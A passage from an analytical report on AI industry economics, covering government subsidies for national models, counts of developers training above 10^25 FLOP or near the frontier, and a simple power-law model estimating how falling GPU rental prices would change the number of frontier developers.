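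Apertus's design explains some of it, because the model isn't a mixture of experts and uses all 70 billion of its parameters for every token. Data and later tuning probably explain much of the rest, and cheap GPU-hours don't provide either. The next Korean program sets aside 800 billion won, about $600 million, for training data, according to Nam's *Korea to launch $3.5 bil. frontier AI project next year* (2026).

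Motif is the best evidence that subsidies can work, since it reached tenth place in the world with what a ministry official called a small research staff. But programs choose teams that already look promising, so the subsidy may not have caused their later success. EuroHPC, for example, would accept only bidders that had already built a large model. LG and SK Telecom could presumably have found $30 million for chips on their own, in which case the subsidy mostly saved them money. A start-up like Motif or Sarvam is more likely to have trained a bigger model because of the subsidy.

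Continuity is a bigger problem than the size of any one grant. A developer must train a new model every year to stay near the frontier, and few of these programs promise more than a year of computing. Korea changed its plan 15 months after its program began. According to *Korea's 2-track AI strategy casts uncertainty over sovereign model project* (Lee, 2026), the ministry now thinks the 95% target has become harder to reach, and it will start a separate frontier program in March 2027 with 4.7 trillion won ($3.5 billion). The remaining teams don't know whether the two winners will still get the support they were promised.

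The new program is at least large enough for its goal. Nam reports that 3.9 trillion won will go to 10,000 of Nvidia's Vera Rubin GPUs, the generation after Blackwell, and that companies must match the state's investment. Even if each chip were no faster than a B200, the cluster could complete a 10^26 FLOP training run in about 130 days. The older project's whole budget was about 530 billion won, according to the news site Wikitree. Korea seems to have concluded that its first subsidy was too small by a factor of about nine.

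### Languages, skills and independence

Supporters can fairly reply that most of these programs never aimed to match the frontier. *EuroLLM-22B* (2026) describes a model built to cover all 24 official EU languages and 11 others because existing open models perform badly in many of them. By that standard, Apertus does well. It beats the other fully open models in the table on multilingual tests and comes within 1.3 points of Alibaba's. The smaller Apertus 1.5 transcribes Polish speech poorly, getting 44% of words wrong, but the three Chinese audio models that Xu and colleagues tested get 65% to 99% wrong.

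Language coverage alone is a weak reason to train from scratch, though, because a government could adapt a strong open model for a small fraction of the cost. Building skills is a better reason. CSCS engineers now know how to keep a run going on thousands of chips, and they can use that knowledge on the next model or at a new employer. Sridharan and Venkatanarayanan argue in *India Wants AI Champions, Where is Its AI Industry?* that India should judge its policy by the industry it builds, not by how many GPUs it hands out or companies it selects.

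Independence may be the strongest reason to subsidize a national model. Park (2026), in *Why South Korea is racing to build a sovereign AI model*, reports that fear of losing access to foreign models sped up Seoul's plans for systems to defend critical infrastructure. Open weights only partly reduce this risk, because foreign developers can stop releasing them. A national model two years behind might still be a useful fallback, although it would be a poor defense against attackers using newer models.

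The independence is also incomplete because the chips are foreign. Apertus, Sarvam's models and the Korean project all depend on Nvidia, and so will Korea's frontier program. However, Upstage is working with the Korean chipmaker FuriosaAI, and the EU wants to leave room for European suppliers in its gigafactories.

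## How the number of developers has changed since 2023

Subsidized teams are a small part of the field. The number of developers that had trained a model above 10^25 FLOP grew from 3 at the end of 2023 to at least 13 at the end of 2025. But the number within a year of the best public models has barely changed recently, from 8 at the end of 2025 to 8 or 9 in May 2026.

### Developers above 10^25 FLOP

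Epoch AI lists 33 models trained with more than 10^25 FLOP, from only 12 developers. OpenAI made eight of them, Google six and Anthropic five, so three companies account for more than half. Forecasts of model counts are therefore a poor guide to the number of developers. Kumar and Manning expect 103 to 306 models above that threshold by the end of 2028, but many will be successors from the same few companies.

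The list stops in mid-2025. Alibaba's Qwen3-Max followed that September, and Epoch AI estimates that its training used 1.5 × 10^25 FLOP. Adding Alibaba brings the total to 13 developers.

| Year | Developers releasing a model above 10^25 FLOP | First-timers | Total so far |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2023 | 3 | OpenAI, Google, Inflection | 3 |
| 2024 | 10 or 11 | Anthropic, Mistral, Z.ai, Aramco, Nvidia, Meta, xAI, ByteDance | 11 |
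| 2025 | at least 6 | Huawei, Alibaba | 13 |

The 2024 figure depends on the compute estimate for Inflection-2.5. Inflection said the model took 40% of GPT-4's compute, or about 8.4 × 10^24 FLOP. Epoch AI lists it at 10^25 because it outperformed its predecessor, for which Inflection had reported 10^25. Epoch AI's cost data uses 8.0 × 10^24.

DeepSeek (with V4-Pro) and Moonshot (with Kimi K3) probably passed the threshold in 2026, bringing the total to 15. The total is cumulative, so it doesn't fall when a developer stops training at this scale. Aramco, Mistral, Nvidia and ByteDance have no 2025 model on the list, though some of them may have trained one without publishing enough to estimate its compute.

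Many of the estimates are rough. Epoch AI's benchmark method is off by a factor of 2.2 on average. If every estimate were too high by that much, only seven of the 13 developers would stay above the line: OpenAI, Google, Anthropic, Meta, xAI, Z.ai and ByteDance. This assumption is too pessimistic, because Epoch AI calculated some of the estimates for the other six, such as Nvidia's, from known parameter and token counts. The count could also rise if some of the 22 borderline models are above the line.

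Anthropic's December disclosure, reported by IT之家, suggests that the compute estimates for Claude are too high. Anthropic still belongs in this count because it expects a 10^25 FLOP threshold to cover more of its models, but the error matters more at 10^26 FLOP.

The first model that Epoch AI places above 10^26 FLOP is xAI's Grok-3, from February 2025, and Epoch AI projects around 30 such models by the start of 2027. That projection now looks high, at least for Anthropic's share. Epoch AI also lists Claude Opus 4 at 1.5 × 10^26 FLOP, but marks the estimate as speculative and based it partly on scaling up from a smaller Claude model. Nesov infers that Opus 4.5 to 4.8 probably used less than 10^26 FLOP, which casts some doubt on the Opus 4 estimate, although an older model can be larger than its successors. Without Opus 4, xAI is the only developer on the list with a model above 10^26 FLOP.

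### Developers near the frontier

Epoch AI's capability index allows two other counts. One includes developers whose best model scores within 8 points of the top model, because 8 points was the average gap between open-weight and closed models in early 2026. The other includes developers whose best model matches the best public model of a year earlier.

| Date | Best model | Developers within 8 points | Best model a year earlier | Developers within a year |
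|---|---|---|---|---|
| End of 2024 | o1 (142.8) | probably 1 | GPT-4 (126.0) | at least 6 |
| End of 2025 | GPT-5.2 Pro (154.2) | 5 | o1 (142.8) | 8 |
| End of May 2026 | GPT-5.5 Pro (159.4) | 5 | o3 (147.3) | 8, or 9 with DeepSeek |

Few developers were at the frontier in 2023. According to Epoch AI, GPT-4 led the index for about a year after its release, and no later model has led for much more than three months.

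The figures for 2024 are the roughest. The six developers counted are OpenAI, Anthropic, Google, Meta, xAI and DeepSeek, but others such as Alibaba and Mistral had probably matched GPT-4 too. By December 2024 GPT-4 was 21 months old, so followers had an unusually long time to catch up. Meanwhile, OpenAI's o1 had raised the top score on the index well above the followers' scores. DeepSeek-V3, released that December, scored 133.1, almost ten points below o1.

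At the end of 2025, the eight were OpenAI, Google, Anthropic, xAI, DeepSeek, Alibaba, Moonshot and Z.ai. Six of them are also among the 13 developers in the compute count. DeepSeek and Moonshot are not, because they joined the eight with models trained on less than 5 × 10^24 FLOP.

By May 2026, Meta had joined the near-frontier group, and xAI was still in it by less than 0.2 points. DeepSeek's V3.2 had fallen just short. Its newer V4-Pro had no index score yet, but it would qualify if DeepSeek is right that the model trails the frontier by three to six months.

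In July, Interconnects ranked developers by their best models, and its top eight are the eight that remain in the May ranking when DeepSeek is removed. The order had changed a lot, with Moonshot third and Google seventh. The agreement is reassuring but not independent evidence, since both rankings rely on public benchmarks. Both could also miss a developer whose models few outsiders test, and ByteDance might be one.

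Developers have to keep releasing better models to stay within a year of the frontier, because the top score has risen by about 14 points a year since September 2024, according to Epoch AI. By mid-December 2026, they will need a score of about 154. In May, only OpenAI, Google, Anthropic and Meta had a model that good, so the other four developers had seven months to produce one. Moonshot's Kimi K3 probably reaches that score.

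### How far open-weight models trail

The latest broad estimate is that open-weight models lag the best models of any kind by an average of four months. For each day from January 1 to May 28, 2026, Epoch AI identified the open-weight model with the highest score so far, then found the most recent date on which the best model of any kind was not significantly better. The lag for each day is the time since that date.

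The "not significantly better" test is generous to open-weight models. Epoch AI recalculated the scores many times from random resamples of the benchmark results and counted an open-weight model as having caught up if it scored higher in at least 5% of the recalculations. If the open-weight model must have the higher score outright, the average lag grows to six months.

Kimi K2.6 illustrates the stricter test. It scored 151.6 in April 2026, more than GPT-5 (150.0) but less than Gemini 3 Pro (153.5), which Google released on November 18, 2025. K2.6 was therefore about five months behind the frontier when it was released. By May 28, the lag had grown to more than six months because the index still had no stronger open-weight model.

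In October 2025, Epoch AI put the average lag since 2023 at three months, so by its method open-weight models have since fallen slightly further behind. *How far behind is open-source AI?* (yaroslavvb, 2026) finds that the lag instead shrank, from 9.8 months in December 2024 to 3.4 months in June 2026. It uses a different index and measures the lag only on the day a new open-weight model comes out, when the lag is at its shortest. It also scores old models on today's hard tests, which makes the early figures noisy.

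Open-weight models tend to lag further behind the frontier on narrower tests. Epoch AI found a lag of about seven months on a test of visual reasoning about furniture assembly. The British government's AI Security Institute (AISI) found a gap of four to seven months in its first analysis of cyber skills, published this summer, according to Semafor's *Open-weight AI models are catching up to the frontier, analysis finds* (2026). Epoch AI notes that open-weight models also do worse on private benchmarks, plausibly because their developers tune them harder for the public ones. Interconnects suggests that the overall gap after Kimi K3's release is three to five months.

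The lag depends only on the best open-weight developer. It would be four months whether one company or ten had got that close, so it can shrink while the number of developers falls.

### Entries and exits

The table lists some of the clearest changes since 2023. An entry here means a developer's first near-frontier model or a serious attempt to train one.

| Date | Developer | Change |
|---|---|---|
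| November 2023 | Inflection | Entered with Inflection-2, at 10^25 FLOP |
| March 2024 | Inflection | Left when Microsoft hired most of its staff |
| June 2024 | Adept | Left when Amazon hired several of its founders |
| August 2024 | Character.AI | Began to rely more on other companies' models after Google hired its founders |
| December 2024 | DeepSeek | Entered with V3, seven points above GPT-4 |
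| January 2025 | 01.AI | Gave up on training the largest models |
| July 2025 | Moonshot | Entered with Kimi K2, at 140.6 on the index |
| January 2026 | Arcee | Borderline entry with Trinity Large |
| April 2026 | Meta | Returned with Muse Spark, at 155.1, after falling more than a year behind |
| Mid-2026 | Thinking Machines | First model, Inkling, strong but not in Kimi K3's class |
| August 2026 | Motif | Tenth in the world on one index, with subsidized chips |

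Most exits have no known date because the smaller groups switched to fine-tuning other companies' models without announcing it. Cheah thought that fewer than 50 teams were left in October 2024, and that fewer than 20 of them were making models of 70 billion parameters or more. The second figure is consistent with the count based on training compute, since training a 70-billion-parameter model can take much less than 10^25 FLOP.

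Several of the companies that stopped training near-frontier models were short of people rather than chips. Microsoft, Amazon and Google had hired away their founders and researchers, and a lower price per GPU-hour would not have brought those people back.

### Did entry follow prices?

A developer releases a model some time after it signs the contract for the chips. Arcee released Trinity Large about six months after deciding to train large models, and a developer that also has to work out its own methods may need a year. The table therefore compares each year's prices with the number of developers that first passed 10^25 FLOP in the following year. The prices are the ranges given earlier for one-year H100 contracts.

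| Contracts signed in | Price per H100-hour | Models released in | New developers above 10^25 FLOP |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2023 | $2.65–3.40 | 2024 | 8 |
| 2024 | $1.90–2.50 | 2025 | 2 |
| 2025 | $1.45–2.10 | 2026 | probably 2 |
| 2026 | $2.00–2.70 in March | 2027 | – |

Entry was fastest after the year with the highest prices. The money that investors and large companies put into AI in 2023 could have caused both the high prices and the rapid entry. Each developer can also cross a fixed threshold for the first time only once, so fewer obvious candidates remain over time.

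Most of the ten developers that first crossed 10^25 FLOP in 2024 and 2025 could have afforded to do so at early 2023 prices. Between early 2023 and October 2025, the fall in contract prices saved about $9 million on a final training run of that size, or $90 million if development takes ten times as much compute as the final run. Six of the ten were large established companies: Aramco, Nvidia, Meta, ByteDance, Huawei and Alibaba. Anthropic and xAI had raised billions. The price might have determined whether Mistral and Z.ai could train such a model, but both did so in early 2024, before most of the fall.

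The number of developers within a year of the frontier stayed at about eight between December 2025 and May 2026, while contract prices rose by 38% from their low. This doesn't settle the question either, because developers had probably signed for most of the chips used to train their models before prices rose. If higher prices have kept any developers out, the effect should appear in releases from late 2026 onward, which the latest full counts don't cover.

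The best evidence that price matters comes from one company, Arcee, which could not have afforded its 2025 project on the same chips at November 2026 prices. Low prices probably allowed it to join the near-frontier developers, though it only barely qualifies.

### What else changed

Compute budgets grew far more than compute prices changed. According to You's figures, Anthropic's annualized compute spending rose roughly 90-fold between 2023 and the third quarter of 2026. When budgets grow that much, the effect of a price change of a third or a half is hard to detect in any well-funded developer's behavior. Such a change should matter more to small developers, but counts based on model capability include few of them.

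Followers also learned from published research. Interconnects traces one of Kimi K3's main design changes to gated delta networks, a method that researchers, many of them at universities, introduced in late 2024. By mid-2026, several large models used it. Developers that adopted such methods would have needed less compute in 2026 than in 2024 even if GPU rental prices had not changed.

Export controls weaken the effect of American compute rental prices on the number of Chinese developers near the frontier. Four of the eight developers near the frontier at the end of 2025 were Chinese, and they were often limited by how many chips they could get. Interconnects reports that Chinese labs have obtained meaningful amounts of training compute by getting around the controls, and that until recently they had fewer customers to serve, so they could use more of their compute for training. Government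 support also matters. The Korean government paid for the chips Motif trained on, and the Saudi government owns most of Aramco.

The number of developers also affects prices. The exits of March to August 2024 came while contract prices were falling from around $2.35 to $2.00, and startups that stopped training put their unused GPU time on the market. But the number of chips may have been modest. If 30 small teams had quit and each had held 1,280 H100s, ten times Cheah's minimum for training from scratch, they would have released about 38,000, roughly a quarter of the H100s in Colossus 1.

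A developer can also lower rental prices without leaving the field, as when Meta and xAI began moving from rented clusters to their own.

In 2026, however, the leading labs' demand for compute raised rents and left fewer large clusters for other developers. Anthropic and OpenAI have been adding compute faster than the world as a whole, and Epoch AI thinks the top labs may hold a much larger share of global compute within a few years. If the number of developers falls in 2027, the higher price may be only part of the reason, because some newcomers will have had the money but found no large cluster to rent.

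## Estimating how many developers a price fall would add

So much else changed after 2023 that the historical record can't isolate the effect of falling compute prices. A simple model can still show which assumptions lead to many new developers and which lead to none.

### A fixed target

Suppose a model costs $100 million to develop. Compute accounts for $60 million, and the other $40 million goes to staff, data and other things whose cost doesn't depend on chip prices. If compute gets 75% cheaper, the compute bill falls to $15 million and the total to $55 million. In general, if compute is a share s of the cost and its price falls to a fraction p of the old price, the cost falls to a fraction

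k = 1 − s + s × p

With s = 0.6 and p = 0.25, k is 0.55, so a 75% cut in the price of compute lowers the project's cost by only 45%.

The number of organizations that can afford $55 million but not $100 million depends on how budgets are distributed. Company sizes and personal fortunes roughly follow a power law at the top, and AI budgets may do so too. The number of organizations with a budget of at least B is then

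N(B) = K × B^(−a)

where K is a constant and a measures how fast organizations thin out as budgets rise. If the cost falls to a fraction k, the number that can afford it grows by a factor of (1/k)^a. For a = 1 and k = 0.55, that is about 1.8.

If better methods also cut the compute needed for the same capability to a sixth, the compute bill drops from $15 million to $2.5 million and the total cost to $42.5 million. Then k is about 0.43, and the number of developers grows by a factor of about 2.4. The sixfold efficiency gain adds little because compute was only 27% of the total cost after the price fall, and it is now 6%. Even if compute were free, the total cost would be $40 million and the number of developers would grow by a factor of 2.5.

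At that point, pay matters more than chip prices. If staff and other costs rose by 20%, the extra $8 million would cancel almost two-thirds of the savings from the efficiency gain. Such a rise is plausible because the newcomers would all be competing for the same few engineers.

The table shows how much the number of developers grows under other assumptions, without any efficiency gain.

| Compute share s | Price fall | Cost k | a = 0.5 | a = 1 | a = 1.5 |
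|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.4 | 50% | 0.80 | 1.1 | 1.3 | 1.4 |
| 0.4 | 75% | 0.70 | 1.2 | 1.4 | 1.7 |
| 0.6 | 50% | 0.70 | 1.2 | 1.4 | 1.7 |
| 0.6 | 75% | 0.55 | 1.3 | 1.8 | 2.5 |
| 0.75 | 50% | 0.63 | 1.3 | 1.6 | 2.0 |
| 0.75 | 75% | 0.44 | 1.5 | 2.3 | 3.5 |
| 0.9 | 50% | 0.55 | 1.3 | 1.8 | 2.5 |
| 0.9 | 75% | 0.33 | 1.8 | 3.1 | 5.4 |

A compute share of 0.6 is realistic for a company that develops models continuously. In Epoch AI's spending breakdown for 2025, research compute was 59% of Anthropic's expenses, 51% of MiniMax's and 60% of Z.ai's, leaving out the compute that served customers. Some of the remaining expenses, such as marketing, aren't development costs, so compute's share of development costs may be somewhat higher.

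Compute's share of a single project's cost depends on the size of the run. With MiniMax's payroll of $64 million a year and a development multiplier of four, compute is about 91% of the cost of a 10^26 FLOP project, but only 37% for a run the size of Kimi K2.5's. With a = 1, a 75% price fall would therefore triple the number of organizations able to afford the larger project, but raise the number able to afford the smaller one by only about 39%. Most followers near the frontier got there with small runs, so cheaper chips would help them less than headline training costs suggest.

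### How quickly developers thin out as budgets rise

The value of a is harder to pin down, because few developers publish their budgets. The best data are for the five leading labs. Epoch AI estimates how much computing capacity each of them used in December 2025, in H100-equivalents:

| Lab | Median estimate | 90% range |
|---|---|---|
| OpenAI | 1.74 million | 1.25–2.19 million |
| Google DeepMind | 1.58 million | 1.01–2.55 million |
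| Anthropic | 1.19 million | 0.84–1.72 million |
| Meta Superintelligence Labs | 1.00 million | 0.61–1.64 million |
| SpaceXAI | 0.62 million | 0.55–0.70 million |

The usual estimator for a power law gives a ≈ 1.3 for the medians, but with five labs the standard error is about 0.6. The figures also include compute for serving customers and don't cover the smaller developers who would benefit from a price fall.

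A wider range of budgets gives a lower estimate of a. Cheah thought in 2024 that fewer than 50 teams might want at least 128 H100s for training from scratch. Renting that many for a year at $2 an hour each costs $2.2 million. OpenAI spent about $5 billion on research compute in 2024. If one developer had a budget of $5 billion and 50 had at least $2.2 million, then a is about 0.5. Cheah's count understates how many organizations had that much money, because it leaves out those that didn't want to train a model. Leaving them out is reasonable for predicting entry, since many of them wouldn't train one at any price.

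Counting developers by training compute gives an estimate in between. By the end of 2025, at least 13 developers had passed 10^25 FLOP and one or two had passed 10^26, which implies that a is between 0.8 and 1.1.

Forecasters disagree about this too. Epoch AI's *How many AI models will exceed compute thresholds?* (2025) includes scenarios in which 3, 11 or 56 models in 2030 use more than a tenth of the compute of the largest run. If one model is at the top and the rest follow a power law, a is about 0.5, 1.0 or 1.7, respectively. These are counts of models, though, and one developer may release several.

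A value of a between 0.5 and 1 seems most reasonable, so the factor of 1.8 is near the upper end of the growth in developers that a 75% price fall would cause. With a = 0.5, the number of developers would grow by only about a third. A smooth curve also describes a group this small only crudely, because there may be four organizations with budgets just under the old cost, or none.

### When leaders use cheap compute too

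A near-frontier developer has to match a recent model from the leaders, who also pay the lower price. If they respond by training larger models, followers need more compute to match them. Let c be the amount of compute the follower now needs, divided by what it needed before. The cost becomes

k = 1 − s + s × p × c

The table shows the effect of a 75% price fall when the follower has to match a model that the leaders trained at the new price. It assumes s = 0.6 and a = 1.

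| Leaders' next run | Leaders' spending on that run | Follower's cost k | Growth in developers |
|---|---|---|---|
| Same size | Down 75% | 0.55 | 1.8 times |
| Twice as large | Down 50% | 0.70 | 1.4 times |
| Four times as large | Unchanged | 1.00 | None |
| Six times as large | Up 50% | 1.30 | Falls to 0.8 times |

If the leaders spend the same amount as before, the follower saves nothing. If cheaper compute leads them to spend more, a price fall can reduce the number of developers. A larger value of a makes the gain or loss bigger but doesn't change the point at which a gain becomes a loss.

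Leading developers have often spent more as compute got cheaper. Pilz and colleagues cite a thirtyfold rise in AI companies' investment in compute between 2013 and 2021. Axios' *AI's compute wars* (2026) reports that compute costs fell this year, but usage grew so fast that total spending kept rising. Economists call this a Jevons paradox, after the Victorian economist who noticed that more efficient steam engines increased coal use.

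However, total compute spending covers more than final training runs. Anthropic's has been growing about fourfold a year, yet most of its 2026 models used less than 10^26 FLOP. When chips get cheaper, a lab can use the extra compute for experiments and serving customers, and keep its final runs about the same size. The experiments may still produce better methods that raise the level followers have to reach, but followers can eventually learn those methods, whereas they have to pay for a larger run themselves. A rough doubling of the leaders' runs therefore seems more plausible than a fourfold increase.

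For about a year after a price fall, followers only have to match models trained at the old price, so a newcomer as quick as Arcee could use that year to catch up once. To stay near the frontier, it would then have to match models the leaders had trained at the lower price.

The efficiency gain in the fixed-target example should be left out of this calculation, because steady efficiency gains already lower the cost of matching a year-old model even without a fall in compute prices. Only a gain that the leaders don't share would help near-frontier followers more than usual.

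Suppose, for example, that distillation cuts the compute a follower needs to a third. With s = 0.6 and unchanged chip prices, the cost falls to 0.6 of its original level, and for a = 1 the number of developers grows by a factor of 1.7. That is more than a shared 75% price fall would produce if the leaders doubled their runs. But many followers presumably distill now, so the current count may already include much of this gain.

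### More chips or less money

Compute can get cheaper because more chips compete for the same money, or because less money competes for the same chips. The model so far has assumed that budgets stay the same, which fits only the case of more chips. If budgets change to a fraction m of their old size, the number of developers changes by a factor of

(m / k)^a

The number of developers able to train near-frontier models grows only if m, the ratio of new budgets to old, is larger than k, the ratio of new training costs to old. If compute makes up 60% of the training cost and its price falls by 75%, the total cost falls by 45%, so the number of developers shrinks only if budgets fall by more than 45%.

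Computing capacity would have to quadruple for extra supply alone to cut the price by 75%, assuming total spending on compute stays the same and all the chips remain in use. Even if the only existing chips were those shipped in 2026, the shipments JPMorgan forecasts for 2027 would multiply the number of chips by only about 2.4. Newer chips are faster, so capacity would grow by more than that, but lower prices would also attract more customers. A 75% fall from March's contract price would also reach the range of the price floor, and owners would stop buying new chips well before that.

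Halving compute prices would increase the number of developers by 20% to 43%, assuming that budgets and the training target stay fixed and that compute initially accounts for 60% of the total cost. The increase might be slightly larger in practice because owners with idle chips also accept shorter contracts and smaller prepayments, which the model leaves out.

If investors pull back instead, and the number of chips in use doesn't change, a 75% price fall means total spending on compute also falls by 75%. If each developer's compute budget falls by that much and the rest of its budget stays the same, its total budget falls to 0.4 + 0.6 × 0.25 = 0.55 of what it was. The project's cost falls by the same proportion, so the number of developers who can afford it doesn't change.

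Investors who lose faith in AI would probably cut funding for staff as well as compute. If total budgets fall by 75%, m / k is 0.25 / 0.55, and the number of developers falls to 45% of its earlier level for a = 1, or 67% for a = 0.5. A slump might also lower pay. If staff and other costs halved, k would be 0.35 and the number of developers would still fall, to 71% for a = 1.

The table starts from the eight developers near the frontier and assumes a 75% price fall.

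| Cause and response | Follower's cost k | Budgets m | Developers, a = 0.5 | Developers, a = 1 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| More chips, target unchanged | 0.55 | 1.00 | 11 | 15 |
| More chips, leaders double their runs | 0.70 | 1.00 | 10 | 11 |
| More chips, leaders quadruple their runs | 1.00 | 1.00 | 8 | 8 |
| Less money, only compute budgets fall | 0.55 | 0.55 | 8 | 8 |
| Less money, all budgets fall by 75% | 0.55 | 0.25 | 5 | 4 |

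In the two rows with less money, the leaders' compute budgets fall as fast as the price, so their training runs stay the same size and the target doesn't rise.

The numbers above eight are probably too high, because training a near-frontier model takes more than money. If half of the newcomers couldn't find the engineers or a suitable cluster, the second row would show one or two added developers instead of two or three. A reasonable estimate is therefore that a 75% price fall caused by more chips would add one to three developers, or close to zero if the leaders spent the whole saving on larger runs.

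A loss of investment would also harm some developers much more than others. The table uses Epoch AI's 2025 figures to show what share of each company's total expenses its revenue covered, and what share it would have covered if all its compute had cost 75% less.

| Company | Revenue | Expenses | Covered by revenue | Covered with 75% cheaper compute |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Anthropic, 2025 | $4.5 billion | $9.7 billion | 46% | 98% |
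| MiniMax, January to September 2025 | $53 million | $314 million | 17% | 30% |
| Z.ai, January to June 2025 | $27 million | $312 million | 9% | 16% |

At the lower price, Anthropic could almost have covered its costs from revenue, while the two smaller companies would still have depended on investors. This comparison generously assumes that revenue stays the same, though competition would probably force all three to lower their prices. But the gap is large, and Epoch AI reported in October 2026 that China's six leading AI companies together earned only about a tenth as much AI revenue as OpenAI and Anthropic. Developers with a rich parent company, such as Alibaba, or cash reserves, such as DeepSeek, could keep going longer than their revenue alone would allow.

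An investment slump would eventually reduce the supply of chips as well. Epoch AI estimated in June that capital spending at five large American technology companies was on track to exceed their operating cash flow in the third quarter of 2026. They would then need outside money to keep building at the same pace. If they cut their chip orders, compute would stop getting cheaper after a while, possibly before any newcomer had finished a model.

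The price fall of 2024 had both causes, since late deliveries added chips just as investors cut their funding. In the model, the added chips raise the number of developers and the funding cuts lower it, which may be one reason why so few developers entered after prices fell.

### Forecasts of models above compute thresholds

None of the main published forecasts gives the number of developers. Epoch AI forecast the number of notable models and left the number of developers to future work. It first projected the size of the largest training run from investment, chip price-performance and training time. It then assumed that compute would be spread over other models roughly as it had been since 2010, and drew random samples to count how many models would pass each compute threshold.

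The forecast has three scenarios. The cluster column is the purchase cost of the hardware for the largest run.

| Scenario | Largest cluster in 2030 | Models above 10^26 FLOP by 2027 | Models above 10^26 FLOP by 2030 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Conservative | $30 billion | 10 | 61 |
| Median | $200 billion | 30 | 235 |
| Aggressive | $1 trillion | 80 | 528 |

The conservative scenario is the closest published equivalent of a price fall caused by less investment. In this scenario, companies finish the clusters already under construction, investment then levels off, and only one or two developers keep spending at the top level. The number of models above the fixed threshold of 10^26 FLOP still grows sixfold in three years, even though few companies can afford to train at the frontier.

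Converting these model forecasts into numbers of developers involves a lot of guesswork. Epoch AI's list of models above 10^25 FLOP averages 2.75 models per developer. At that rate, 235 models would mean about 85 developers. If each developer released eight models, as OpenAI already has, 235 models would mean about 29 developers, and the conservative scenario's 61 models would mean about 8. Anthropic's disclosure also suggests that the forecast's starting point was too high.

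Chip price performance had little effect on these forecasts. Epoch AI varied each assumption between a low and a high value and found that the total number of models and the spread of compute across them mattered much more. Plausible values for chip performance and run length differed by a factor of 3 to 10, while plausible values for 2030 investment differed by a factor of about 300.

That result doesn't rule out a large effect from a sudden price fall, because the forecast assumes gradual improvement. In its median case, price performance improves about 1.3-fold a year, so a 75% price fall would bring more than five years of improvement at once. The forecast also treats investment as independent of chip prices. If investors spend more when compute gets cheaper, some of the effect the forecast attributes to investment comes from prices.

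Training near the frontier requires so much money that a discount may hardly matter. According to Epoch AI's *AI in 2030*, the largest models of 2030 will require investments of hundreds of billions of dollars if current trends continue. It lists investor sentiment as one of the most credible reasons those trends might stop. With a 75% discount, a $200 billion cluster would still cost $50 billion, nearly seven times what DeepSeek raised in its 2026 funding round.

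### Reasons to expect a large increase

A follower doesn't need to close the gap in compute if that gap stops mattering. Gundlach, Lynch and Thompson (2025), in *Meek Models Shall Inherit the Earth*, argue that this will happen because extra compute brings diminishing returns. They start from a published formula for the loss of a well-trained model:

L = 1,070 × C^(−0.155) + 1.7

A loss of 1.7 remains no matter how much compute is used. The comparison is between a leader whose spending grows 3.57-fold a year and a developer on a fixed budget. Both get the same gains from chips (1.4-fold a year) and methods (2.8-fold a year). The leader's advantage in loss grows for a little over three years and then shrinks, even though its lead in compute keeps growing.

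By the same formula, if a price fall lets both developers buy four times as much compute, the removable part of each one's loss shrinks by about 19%. The gap between them shrinks by the same percentage, even though the follower still has the same fraction of the leader's compute. If customers only need a certain level of accuracy, more followers will be able to provide it.

The evidence for this convergence is mixed. Gundlach and colleagues found that models that are cheap to run had very quickly closed the gap with the best models on a knowledge test. But when they used parameter counts as a rough stand-in for training budgets, the gap seemed to stay the same or grow. They also warn that the pattern may not hold for models trained with reinforcement learning or synthetic data, because these models learn from more than a fixed body of human text.

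A follow-up paper, *Two AI Metrics Diverged* (Fogelson, Brown and colleagues, 2026), makes the argument more precise but also weakens it. It proves that the gap eventually closes on any measure with an upper limit, such as a test scored from 0 to 100%. On measures without an upper limit, assuming reasonably smooth growth, the gap closes only if the measure grows more slowly than the logarithm of the logarithm of compute, and very few do.

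Two programmers might therefore reach opposite conclusions about the same models. One wants an AI agent to complete tasks of a fixed length correctly. Success can't exceed 100%, so a cheap model will eventually be good enough. The other wants the agent to take on ever longer tasks, where the better-funded model stays ahead. Reliability can likewise be measured by success rate, which has a ceiling, or by how many times the error rate has been halved, which doesn't. Fogelson and colleagues calculate that each halving takes roughly 90 times as much training compute. A leader's error rate of 0.1% and a follower's of 1% look almost the same on a test, but a company that runs a million tasks a day would have about 1,000 failures a day with the leader's model and 10,000 with the follower's.

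Epoch AI's capability index, the main basis for the near-frontier count, resembles the measures that have no upper limit. It rises roughly with the logarithm of compute, so if every developer uses four times as much compute, every score rises by about the same amount and the order stays the same. Convergence could therefore increase the number of companies with a useful model without increasing the number within a year of the frontier.

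Past competition gives another reason for optimism. *Concentrating Intelligence* (Korinek and Vipra, 2024) reports that by November 2024, 16 labs had models that ranked above the original GPT-4 in a public comparison based on users' votes. Only six developers certainly matched GPT-4 on Epoch AI's index, and the gap is partly because users' votes also reward style. The paper also notes that xAI reached the top three within 17 months of its founding, which suggests that anyone willing to spend enough could enter. But xAI had billions of dollars, so its rise is weak evidence about companies whose entry depends on the price of a GPU-hour.

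### Reasons to expect a small one

If a fall in compute prices benefits every developer equally, a tenfold gap in compute stays tenfold. In April, Epoch AI considered whether developers with a tenth of the leaders' compute could make up the difference in other ways. It doubted that they would find new methods faster, because testing ideas takes compute and the richest labs can pay the best researchers more. Copying the leaders helps, but leaders can also copy followers, especially those that publish their weights.

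Epoch AI considered distillation more promising. It guessed, with low confidence, that distillation narrows the compute gap by a factor of several but doesn't close a tenfold gap. In one experiment, smaller models trained on DeepSeek-R1's answers did as well on hard science questions as models with several times as much pretraining compute, and as well on math as models with orders of magnitude more. These results may overstate the general benefit, because distilled models are often worse at recalling facts.

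Chinese developers have stayed closer to the frontier than this reasoning predicts, so it probably underestimates what followers can learn. Its main point still holds, because a price fall helps leaders and followers equally and so can't explain why followers would catch up.

A developer that can afford to train a model may still find it a poor investment. Korinek and Vipra describe a business with high fixed costs and low running costs, in which one model can serve many industries. A company with more customers can spread its development costs over all of them. In 2024, according to many observers, the leading labs charged barely enough to cover the cost of running their models. A newcomer charging similar prices would have had little left to repay its investors. Cheaper compute reduces the development costs a newcomer has to recover, but it also lets competitors charge less.

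Goldstein and Salib (2026) argue in *AI Is not a Natural Monopoly* that some monopoly power can be essential for encouraging innovation, and that the AI industry is highly innovative despite having few firms. If they are right, investors may be reluctant to fund a tenth or eleventh near-frontier developer because it would have little power over prices.

Pilz and colleagues add that leaders can keep their customers even after losing most of their technical advantage, for example by building their models into products people already use. In some markets, a small advantage is worth a lot. A trading firm that acts a moment sooner than its rivals can take most of the profit, so it would pay extra for the best model. A developer a year behind might find no buyers in such a market, even if cheaper chips had halved its training cost.
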